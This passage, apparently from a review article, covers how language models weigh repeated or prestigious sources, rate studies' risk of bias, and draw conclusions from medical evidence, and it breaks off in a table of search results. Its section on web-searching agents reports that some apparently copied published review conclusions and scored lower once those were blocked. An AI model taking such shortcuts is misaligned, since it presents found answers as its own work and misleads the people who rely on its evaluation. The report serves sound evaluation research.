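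Clearer evidence had only a small effect on any of the five models. Forced choices may understate this effect, because a model could give better evidence some extra weight and still pick the same cabinet. The models' responses to shared origin also depended on the arrangement of the case. In another part of the study, separate observations changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points on average, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4.

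Instructions worked better in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues than in the one by Schuster and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a ledger of each source's track record and the origin of each report, then added a rule that reports from the same evidence are not independent corroboration. The rule increased the effect of a separate observation by 19 to 22 points. It also made the two larger models respond much more to track records, by 39 and 47 points, but barely changed the smallest model's response to them. The ledger may explain the difference between the two experiments, since these models didn't have to work out which reports shared an origin. The researchers didn't try the rule on models from other companies.

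The models in these cases could only pick a side, so the results don't show whether they gave repeated reports the right amount of weight. For *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali designed a test with an exact answer. Two sources each make three reports about a hidden yes/no fact, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers set how much reports from the same source share errors. The prompt includes all of this information, and the model replies with a probability.

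Three matching reports should count as three if their errors are independent, and as fewer the more correlated their errors are, down to one if the errors are perfectly correlated. The third column below shows how confident one should be after three matching reports from one source, starting from even odds.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight of three matching reports | Resulting confidence | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
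|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

These weights are close to those from the formula for correlated errors, which gives 1.9 and 1.4 in the middle rows. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model running without reasoning, gave matching reports too much weight at every level, treating three copies almost as three independent reports. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse, giving three copies weights of 3.4 and 5.5.

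With both models set to low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 missed the exact probability by more than 0.001 in two out of 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in one. These are the most advanced models in any of the studies, and their results show that language models can avoid repetition bias.

Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only each source's first report. The two strong models followed the instruction and became less accurate whenever the later reports contained any new information. When the reports were fully independent, the instruction raised their average squared error by 0.044, about a third of the error a perfect forecaster would make. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were highly correlated and less accurate otherwise. Counting each source once is exactly right only when the later reports are pure copies of the first. Three papers on one cohort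 may fall between copies and independent reports if, for example, the later ones add years of follow-up.

The test gave the models everything they needed for the calculation. In a smaller follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, on a four-step scale. The two strong models, which had matched the exact probability in every case, now matched it in 32% and 44% of cases. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable without the numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed fairly close, giving three matching reports a weight of 1.9 when the correct weight was 1.7.

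A model reading real papers has a harder task, because it must first identify which ones share data. Grouping documents by origin before the model reads them would make this easier. None of these studies tested whether a leading model can find shared datasets in a research literature and discount them without being told.

### Prestige as a stand-in for quality

A model that ignored repetition could still follow the wrong sources. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred governments and newspapers as types of source, though they were given no evidence that those sources were more accurate. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, so popularity influenced them even without repetition.

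In an earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that a document's relevance to the question mattered most when documents conflicted, and that models largely ignored cues people use to judge credibility, as Ross and colleagues summarise it. This is compatible with Schuster and colleagues' finding, because they gave both tables the same format and relevance, which left the source as one of the few things that could affect the choice. On real web pages, differences in relevance may outweigh the effect of the source.

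Attributing copies to well-known news organisations doesn't always make them more convincing either. Metales and colleagues relabelled their three copies as reports from Reuters, AP and BBC News, and no model accepted more of the false claims. phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer, perhaps because three rival organisations would not normally publish identical text. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighted messages differently depending on their claimed origin, even when it was unverified, so anyone could make a message more influential by falsely attributing it to a respected source.

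Prestige is sometimes a reasonable guide, since a national statistics office probably knows a country's population better than an anonymous account does. But Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because interest groups can capture institutions and an individual may know more than an official body. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a research synthesis, a famous journal or a long list of citations is the equivalent of a government label, and neither shows whether a trial's investigators concealed the treatment assignments.

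To weigh studies by quality, a model has to examine how the researchers produced their results and let that affect its conclusion. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models in more than a million trials and found that they reliably recognised fabricated statistics shown in isolation. When they had to combine several sources, they treated the fabricated figures as valid, sometimes after they had pointed out the problem while reasoning.

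## Can language models judge how good a study is?

A synthesis can weight studies by quality only if a person or a program has judged the quality of each one. In most published tests, language models judge risk of bias better than chance, but they miss many studies that expert reviewers consider flawed and mark down many that reviewers consider sound. The reviewers also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any model can match their judgments.

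In a typical test, a model rates a set of studies with one of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tools, and researchers compare its ratings with human ones. The simplest measure is the percentage of ratings that match, but a useless model can score very well on it.

### Agreement and kappa

Suppose human reviewers rate 5 of 100 studies as high risk, and a model rates 5 different studies as high risk.

| | Model: high risk | Model: not high risk |
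|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: high risk | 0 | 5 |
| Reviewers: not high risk | 5 | 90 |

The model and the reviewers agree on 90% of the studies, yet the model has missed every flawed study and raised five false alarms.

Kappa measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own rate of "high risk" ratings but assigned them at random. They would both choose "high risk" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of studies and "not high risk" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means that the raters agree less often than chance would predict. Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

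Kappa is unstable when one rating dominates. If the model and the reviewers had both rated the same two studies "high risk", raw agreement would rise only to 94%, but kappa would rise to 0.37. Many researchers therefore also report one of Gwet's coefficients, which treat chance agreement as rare when nearly all ratings fall into one category. For two categories, Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of "high risk" ratings. Here chance agreement is 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89. AC2 extends AC1 to scales with several levels and gives partial credit for near misses, as weighted versions of kappa do.

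The same table thus gives a kappa of −0.05 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.89. Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree, while a model can get a high AC1 without catching any flawed studies. Sensitivity, the share of flawed studies that the model catches, is therefore also useful to know, and in this example it is zero.

### Observational studies

The two statistics differed almost as much in a real test. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, had GPT-5-mini rate 128 observational studies of the health effects of PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals. The model rated each study under eight headings, such as confounding and selection of participants. For each heading, it received the rating instructions and the passages two human reviewers had picked out. The reference standard was the rating the reviewers had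 agreed on.

GPT-5-mini matched 64.5% of the agreed ratings exactly, with a kappa of 0.199 and an AC2 of 0.882. On the scales the researchers used, that kappa is "poor" and that AC2 is "almost perfect". Both statistics gave partial credit for near misses, but they estimate chance agreement differently when most ratings fall in one category. Of the 1,007 agreed ratings, 924 were "low", 58 "probably low", 25 "probably high" and none "high", so kappa's estimate of chance agreement was very high and AC2's was low.

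Rating everything "low" would have matched 92% of the reviewers' agreed ratings, far more than GPT-5-mini did, but would have missed all 25 "probably high" ones. GPT-5-mini placed 15 of those 25 on the high-risk side of the scale. It also placed more than 70 others there, so about five in six of its high-risk ratings contradicted the reviewers' ratings.

Some of those warnings were justified. A subject expert rechecked the 85 ratings where the model and the reviewers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The expert sided with the reviewers in 40 cases and with the model in 26, and chose something in between in 19. The expert knew which rating came from the model. Nobody rechecked the ratings on which the model and the reviewers agreed, so errors they shared would have gone unnoticed.

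The two reviewers' original ratings matched exactly 81% of the time and fell on the same side of the scale 97.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini's ratings fell on the same side as the reviewers' agreed ratings 92% of the time. The reviewers' kappa with each other was only 0.138, lower than the model's kappa with their agreed ratings, but that doesn't make the model the better judge.

*Comparison of three large language models' ability to assess the risk of bias* (Saadi, Fleti and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT on 171 non-randomised studies that two human teams had given the same ROBINS-I ratings. Each model rated every study twice. Claude gave the same rating both times in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the heading, but those repeated ratings matched the human rating only 14% to 69% of the time. For the overall judgement, Gemini matched the human teams in 40% of studies and GPT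 in 23%.

Repeating a question is a poor check on a model's judgement. When Adam and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times on each rating and took the majority answer, its accuracy barely changed. Saadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Fast and GPT-5.2 Instant, which are the newest models in any of these tests but well behind the leading models of late 2026.

### Randomised trials

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models from spring 2025 on 200 trials. The models rated half of the trials with RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2, and their agreement with Cochrane reviews ranged from a kappa of 0.27 to 0.39. The models rated the other half with RoB 2, and the researchers compared these ratings with those in reviews from four leading medical journals. The table shows the results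 for the overall RoB 2 judgement.

| Model | Kappa | Share of high-risk trials caught | Share of "high risk" ratings that reviewers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.06 | 55% | 38% |
| Grok 3 | 0.09 | 20% | 31% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.12 | 50% | 38% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.13 | 5% | 50% |

Gemini had the highest kappa but caught only 1 in 20 high-risk trials, while ChatGPT o3 had the lowest kappa and caught more than half. The differences in kappa are well within the margin of error, but a reviewer who used kappa to choose a model for flagging high-risk trials could have picked the one that was worst at it.

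In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings with two sets of human ratings. They drew one trial at random from each of 50 published meta-analyses. One set of human ratings came from the original reviewers, and the other from a panel of three people who had not seen the original ratings. The original reviewers rated 6 trials as high risk of bias, the panel rated 11 and ChatGPT-o3 rated 17.

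The panel rated 11 trials as high-risk. The original reviewers gave six trials that rating, and the panel agreed with five. ChatGPT-o3 gave it to 17, but the panel agreed with only five, and the model missed the panel's other six. Greater strictness alone can't explain the model's ratings, because a stricter rater would have flagged all 11 of the panel's trials and some others.

The best result comes from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5 on 97 trials from one Cochrane review of mental health programmes run by community health workers. GPT-5 matched the reviewers' overall judgement in 91% of trials, with a kappa of 0.78, or 0.81 when weighted to penalise near misses less than larger disagreements.

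The choice of trials probably accounts for much of that success. GPT-3.5, a far older model, reached a kappa of 0.42 on the same trials, higher than any of the four newer models reached with RoB 2 in the test by Nyrhi and colleagues. All the trials came from a single review, so one team had rated them by the same standards. The review was published in 2023, so its ratings could have been in GPT-5's training data. Even on these trials, GPT-5's agreement on how well the trials had measured their outcomes was only fair, with a kappa of about 0.3.

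Liang and colleagues also checked whether the trial reports supported GPT-5's reasons. For each answer, a search program found the five most relevant passages, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it. Only 64% of the answers had support, so even a correct rating may lack a sound reason. This figure may be too low, because support rose when GPT-5 saw more passages, and a correct statement that a report omits something is hard to back with a quotation. It may also be too high, because GPT-5 was checking its own work.

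Earlier models did no better on typical samples. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) found only fair agreement between the model and Cochrane reviewers, and changing the prompt or using Claude 3 made little difference. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on only the methods sections of 75 trials. The table compares the tests on the overall judgement. The kappas use different weightings, so small differences between them mean little.

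| Test | Model | Trials and tool | Source of human ratings | Matches | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 41% | 0.22 |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | Cochrane reviews | 51% | 0.22 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | 50, RoB 2 | New panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 97, RoB 2 | One Cochrane review | 91% | 0.78 |

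It isn't clear how much reasoning helps. Across all the questions, GPT-5's answers pointed in the right direction 90% of the time, but this fell to 78% when Liang and colleagues reduced its reasoning to a minimum. But in the test by Nyrhi and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 did about as well without extended reasoning as the reasoning models did.

### How far human reviewers agree

The fairest yardstick for a model is how well human reviewers agree with each other on the same studies. Gandhi and colleagues provide one for their 50 trials:

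| Raters compared | Kappa for the overall judgement |
|---|---|
| Members of the panel with each other | 0.56 |
| Panel and original reviewers | 0.36 |
| Panel and ChatGPT-o3 | 0.23 |
| Original reviewers and ChatGPT-o3 | 0.14 |

The model did worse than either group of people, but the gap is smaller than its low scores suggest. With only 50 trials, the margins of error overlap.

Agreement between human reviewers varies greatly across studies. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual kappa for trained reviewers using RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20, and Rose and colleagues cite estimates of raw agreement from 16% to 81%. Training and clear criteria seem to help. In Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three reviewers who had trained together for a week reached 0.57. A simpler tool may help too. In *Assessment of Bias in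 Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, a 2025 test of a tool with six core items, human reviewers reached 0.49 before discussing their ratings.

If two reviewers barely agree with each other, a model that agrees equally badly with them is only as reliable as one reviewer working alone. Some researchers conclude from such figures that models are close to human performance, but Cochrane uses two reviewers, which gives them a chance to catch each other's slips. Different review teams also make different mistakes, whereas a popular AI tool could make the same mistake in every synthesis it writes.

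### Stated facts and missing details

Models do best when the paper states the answer. GPT-4o matched Cochrane reviewers on randomisation in 79% of trials and on the overall judgement in 51%. ChatGPT-o3's kappa with the panel was 0.43 for randomisation but 0.03 for departures from the intended treatments, where assessors have to work out what happened during the trial and whether it mattered.

Language models have more trouble judging a study's facts than finding them. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) examined 74 disagreements between OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Cochrane reviewers over 29 trials. The model and the reviewers had taken different facts from the trial's paper in 19 of these cases, and had drawn different conclusions from the same facts in the other 55.

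Many of those conclusions depend on how the assessor interprets missing details. Trial reports often leave out parts of the methods, and the assessor must decide whether the researchers skipped a step or just didn't describe it. Huang and colleagues quote a Cochrane reviewer who accepted a trial that didn't mention concealment because an experienced team had run it and the details "were likely omitted for word-count purposes". RoB 2's developers recommend this kind of inference when a trials unit has a good record.

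Newer models usually treat missing information as a warning sign. Adam and colleagues attribute about 40% of GPT-5-mini's disagreements with the reviewers to missing information. For selective reporting, the model rated 54 studies slightly worse than the reviewers did, and in 52 of those cases the reason it gave was the lack of a plan published in advance, though a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what produced its rating.

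A language model is sometimes right to judge a study more strictly than human reviewers did. One trial in Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, assigned treatments using "pre-labelled envelopes". The original reviewers rated the risk of bias from allocation concealment as low. The model rated it as unclear because the trial report didn't specify whether the envelopes were sealed, opaque or numbered, and Li and colleagues agreed with the model's rating.

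GPT-4o tended to make the opposite mistake, rating trials too leniently. Of 53 trials that Cochrane reviewers rated as high risk, it rated 12 as low and 13 as unclear. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026), a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, GPT-4o often credited trials with sound randomisation when they hadn't described allocation concealment. It relied on clues such as the label "prospective RCT" and a well-known hospital. *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments* (Descamps, Resche‐Rigon and colleagues, 2025) discusses another test, on 100 trials, in which GPT-4o's ratings also seemed too optimistic.

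The prompt affects how strict a model is. Gandhi and colleagues told ChatGPT-o3 to rely only on reported information and not to speculate, which may explain some of its harsh ratings. In a synthesis, a lenient model would give too much weight to trials from famous institutions, and a strict one would give too little to sound trials with short methods sections. Adding more studies would not cancel out either error.

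More documents could settle some of these questions, but all four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve trial protocols, even when they had identified the registration number and been told to look the protocol up. Missing protocols weren't the main problem, however. When the researchers replaced the affected ratings with the human ones, ChatGPT o3's kappa for the overall judgement stayed at about 0.05.

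### Better prompts, retraining and human checks

One remedy is to break the task into smaller steps. Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer RoB 2's signalling questions for 40 trials, and its answers matched their reviewers' 83% of the time. Sometimes it reached a judgement that didn't follow from its answers. The researchers discarded those judgements and applied RoB 2's published algorithm to the answers instead. In the 20 trials assessed for the effect of sticking to the treatment, accuracy on the overall judgement rose from 70% to 90%.

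That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had rated all 20 of those trials as high risk, and rating every trial "high risk" automatically would have scored 100%. In the other 20 trials, whose ratings varied more, the algorithm raised accuracy by at most 5 points. The change is still sensible, since ordinary software can apply fixed rules without error.

Prompt optimisation leaves the wording of the instructions to software. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak used a method called GEPA, starting with 30 examples with known ratings for each RoB 1 heading. One model rates the examples, a second reviews its mistakes and proposes new instructions, and the software keeps the versions that do best on different examples. The researchers then compared these prompts with three hand-written ones on 100 trials, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout.

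The median accuracy across the seven headings was 59% for the optimised prompts and 49% for the best hand-written one. The optimised prompts were 30 to 40 percentage points better on random sequence generation and selective reporting. They were much worse on missing outcome data, at 39% compared with 55% to 68% for the hand-written prompts. The software had converted the papers to plain text, so the models couldn't see the flow diagrams that often show how many participants dropped out.

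The improvement on selective reporting probably doesn't reflect better judgement. The optimised prompt scored 78%, but the reviewers had rated 89 of the 100 trials as low risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 89%. Kappa was close to zero. The comparison also disadvantaged two of the hand-written prompts, which used a four-point scale. The researchers converted every "probably yes" and "probably no" to "unclear", although "probably yes" leans towards low risk. The clearest success is in judging the random sequence, which papers usually describe in a sentence that a model can find.

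Retraining is another option. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained a small open-weight model, TRoB-1, on 4,321 RoB 1 ratings from published reviews. They tested it on 161 ratings from 24 new trials. Two clinicians separately chose the passages given to the model and then checked its output.

| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
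|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 60% | 52% |
| Accuracy of TRoB-1 | 74% | 73% |
| Accuracy after the clinician's check | 82% | 84% |
| TRoB-1's errors that the clinician corrected | 13 of 42 | 18 of 43 |

TRoB-1 alone did only slightly better than always answering "low", which would have scored 68%. The clinicians never changed a correct rating to a wrong one, but they corrected fewer than half of the errors. Before deciding, they had seen the model's rating, a supporting quotation and a short explanation, which may have made a wrong rating look convincing. By comparison, the two experts who set the reference standard agreed on 149 of the 161 ratings (93%) before any discussion.

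The workflow took each clinician about eight hours, roughly half as long as each expert spent rating the trials unaided. The first clinician spent most of that time finding passages and less than an hour checking the output. Li, Chen and colleagues also left selective reporting out of the automated part, because judging it requires a comparison with protocols and registry records.

### Automated GRADE ratings

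Rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence is harder, because errors in the earlier judgements carry over. The URSE system automates an adapted version of GRADE with a fixed algorithm. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports that URSE matched the human certainty rating 63.2% of the time (kappa 0.44) in a test on 115 Cochrane reviews.

URSE was most accurate on the parts that depend on a number or a checklist. It scored 97% on imprecision, 98% on the quality of the review's own methods and 90% on inconsistency, but only 73% on risk of bias. If errors in the four parts were independent and any error made the final rating wrong, the final rating would be right 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 62% of the time. That is close to the actual result, though the assumptions are crude. This suggests that better risk-of-bias judgements would improve the final ratings most.

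High scores on the other parts don't mean that URSE applies GRADE as reviewers do. It judges imprecision by the number of participants instead of the confidence interval, but a large trial of a rare outcome can have a very wide interval. It judges inconsistency by I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain. I² can be high even when precise studies differ by amounts too small to matter to patients. *Toward automating GRADE classification* advises against full automation because GRADE depends so much on context.

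Few automated tools for judging study quality are ready for routine use. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review of studies published up to February 2025, found 12 tools. Most handled only randomised trials, and half were still experimental and needed human oversight.

### Retracted and fabricated papers

A fabricated trial can pass a risk-of-bias assessment, because assessors mostly have to rely on the authors' account of what they did. Someone who invents a trial can also invent a computer-generated randomization sequence, sealed opaque envelopes and complete follow-up. A model that rewards explicit detail might even rate the invented trial above an honest one with a brief methods section.

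None of the risk-of-bias tests above deliberately included fabricated trials, so their scores don't show whether a model would notice them. The closest evidence comes from *Trust, but Don't Verify*, whose results suggest that a model could detect fraud when tested on one paper at a time and still include fraudulent findings in a synthesis.

A model can't detect a retraction by reading an old copy of the paper more carefully. A journal retracts a paper by publishing a notice, often years later, and copies without the notice stay in circulation. Lai, Lin and Liu's sample included a trial that its journal retracted after the test. Both o3-mini-high and the Cochrane reviewers had assessed it as an ordinary trial, and removing it changed the model's average accuracy by less than one percentage point. There was no notice to find at the time, so this didn't test whether the model could detect retractions.

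Software can check for retractions by looking up each paper's DOI in a database of notices. The check requires no judgement about the study, but it finds only problems that a journal has already acknowledged.

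## Do AI-assisted reviews reach sound conclusions?

A model can misjudge a study and still reach the right conclusion if the study carried little weight or another error cancelled out the first. It can also describe every study correctly but combine them badly. Researchers therefore test the conclusions directly, usually by comparing them with those of expert reviews.

Models do well in these tests when the studies agree and the evidence is strong. They do much worse when studies conflict or are too weak to settle the question, and they tend to sound confident either way. Most published scores are from models older than the leading models of late 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

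### The same studies, different conclusions

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested only the last step of a review, drawing conclusions from the studies. Their test, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions based on findings from 100 Cochrane reviews. A typical question is whether the risk of cholera is higher, lower or the same with a vaccine compared with a placebo. Each model received the studies behind the reviewers' finding and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't draw a conclusion. "Insufficient data" means that there was too little to analyse.

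The models received the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and only the abstracts of the rest. To make sure the questions were answerable, the team kept only those for which studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time (95% interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Random guessing would score 20%. Five models also answered the questions without seeing any studies.

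| Model | With the studies | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (R1-Distill) | 58.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 36.8% | 11.6% |

Models designed to reason at length did not consistently beat the others, and models with more than 70 billion parameters gained little from their extra size. Retraining on medical text usually lowered accuracy.

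Three clinicians averaged 72% using the same material and spending about ten minutes on each question. Each answered only 20 questions, so the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Their lead over DeepSeek V3 could therefore be due to chance.

The models' accuracy rose with each step in the reviewers' GRADE rating, from very low certainty to high. It also rose with the share of studies that individually supported the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the conclusion and 41% of the time when none did.

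That last comparison is partly circular. To decide whether a study supported the review's conclusion, Polzak and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 only that study and checked whether its answer matched the review's. When a question had only one study, this check was almost the same as the test the model was then given. Two clinicians who repeated the exercise on a sample of questions agreed with DeepSeek V3's labels 74% of the time.

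No leading model of late 2026 seems to have a published score on MedEvidence.

### Weak evidence at face value

Polzak and colleagues describe the models' main failing as a lack of scientific scepticism. Every model did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect". The better models rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". A doctor told that there is "no difference" would conclude that either treatment will do, when one of them could be much worse.

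One question compared daily COVID-19 testing of school contacts with ten days of self-isolation. The only study found no significant difference in symptomatic infections, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. Their question also covered infections without symptoms. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but mentioned none of these problems, and none of the models chose the reviewers' answer.

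Another question concerned methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. In the only trial, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group and by a smaller, nonsignificant amount in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But a significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in the other don't show that the groups differ. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference.

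Models can also miss a real effect by counting how many underpowered studies found a significant result, a mistake human reviewers make too. Three studies of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the studies, survival was better with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, interval 1.01 to 1.46).

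Some answers did show scepticism. The 2025 version of the study includes a trial of 87 premature babies in which two babies in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek V3 was the only one of 24 models to give the correct answer, "uncertain effect", on the grounds that so few cases could not settle the question.

Telling the models to consider study quality didn't reliably help. Polzak and colleagues asked them to summarise each study's design and population and grade its level of evidence before answering. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. The grading scale in the prompt mostly ranked studies by type, so it did little to help the models spot a flawed trial. Showing the models solved examples raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 56% to 62% but lowered DeepSeek V3's to less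 than 58%.

MedEvidence captures only part of what GRADE measures. The annotators gave the answer "lower" both when reviewers wrote that a treatment "reduces" a risk and when they wrote that it "may reduce" it. Since "may" signals low certainty, a model could get full marks on such a question while greatly overstating the certainty of the evidence. The test also doesn't set many weak papers against a few strong ones, so it can't show directly whether volume affects the models' answers.

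In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. The models did much better when given source documents than when working from memory. But when the documents contained false evidence, every model used it to write a coherent but false conclusion.

### Conclusions from the open web

AI tools usually have to find the studies as well. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave agents questions from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews and let them search the web. Because an agent could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion, the researchers ran a "clean-room" version of the test that blocked Cochrane's pages, anything that matched the review's title, and search results newer than the review.

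They split each agent's conclusion, and the reviewers' own, into single facts. Two scores compare them:

precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion covers

Suppose an agent states ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't address three. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the agent covers three of the reviewers' five facts, its recall is 0.6. The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.57 here.

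The best of the first eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 in the clean room. By September 2026, the highest score was GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411. The original systems scored 0.020 to 0.172 higher without the clean room, which suggests that some were finding the answer instead of working it out.

An agent loses points for leaving out a fact and for adding a true one that the review doesn't mention, so a score of 0.411 doesn't mean that 59% of the conclusions are wrong. Contradictions are more serious, and Jung and colleagues found some even in tools that the public and doctors already use, such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence. Those tools scored between 0.361 and 0.522, although they could read the Cochrane reviews.

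### Twelve reviews in two days

The most favourable results come from otto-SR, a system that uses language models to carry out a review from search to analysis. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the usual procedure, in which two people do each task.

| Task | otto-SR | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept during screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
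| Ineligible studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update an issue of 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. They estimated that the same work would have taken people about 12 work-years. In the median review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original reviewers had probably missed. The new meta-analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

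These three changes show that a more complete search can affect a published result, but they don't show that the new conclusions are better. A result may cross the significance threshold even though the evidence has barely changed. Suppose a pooled effect of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.052, which gives a p-value of 0.054. Adding one small study with the same effect and a standard error of 0.20 lowers the pooled standard error to 0.050 and the p-value to 0.047. The result is now statistically significant, but the estimated effect is the same size and almost as uncertain as before.

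The cause of a change also matters, because adding a study that reviewers overlooked corrects a mistake, while adding one published after their search is an ordinary update. Either way, someone still has to assess the added study's risk of bias, and models have a mixed record on that task.

Twelve reviews are also too few to estimate how often conclusions would change. Conclusions changed in three of the 12 (25%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

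### When a missed study or a wrong number matters

The share of studies that a tool finds is a poor measure of how much the missed ones change the conclusion. If a missed study would have carried a share w of the weight in a meta-analysis, and its effect differs by d from the pooled effect of the others, leaving it out shifts the result by w × d. Missing a study that has 5% of the weight and differs by 0.30 shifts the result by only 0.015. If the same study has 40% of the weight, the shift is 0.12, which could make a worthwhile benefit look negligible.

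A tool that keeps missing the same kind of study can bias the result as well as make it less precise. For instance, if it can't read paywalled or older papers, and those papers report smaller effects, its estimate will be too high however many papers it finds. Missing studies at random mostly reduces precision.

Most extraction errors, such as rounding mistakes, are harmless, but a few can decide the result. A common example is entering a standard error where the software expects a standard deviation. In a trial with 100 people per group, the standard error of each group's mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the variance is 100 times too small. The trial then gets 100 times the weight it should have in a fixed-effect average and may outweigh all the others combined. A tool could extract 99% of the data correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because of one such error.

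People make such mistakes too. About 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, according to studies cited in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026).

### A test against a 102-article review

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on each stage of a literature review about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In an earlier published review, some of the same researchers had classified all 102 articles that used the term. Only 18 discussed the plume in any depth, and the other 84 mentioned it in passing.

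Five tools searched for the articles in July and August 2026. Two of them, Codex and Claude Code, are agents that run on the user's own computer, and they searched again after logging in to a university library.

| Tool | Articles found | After library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
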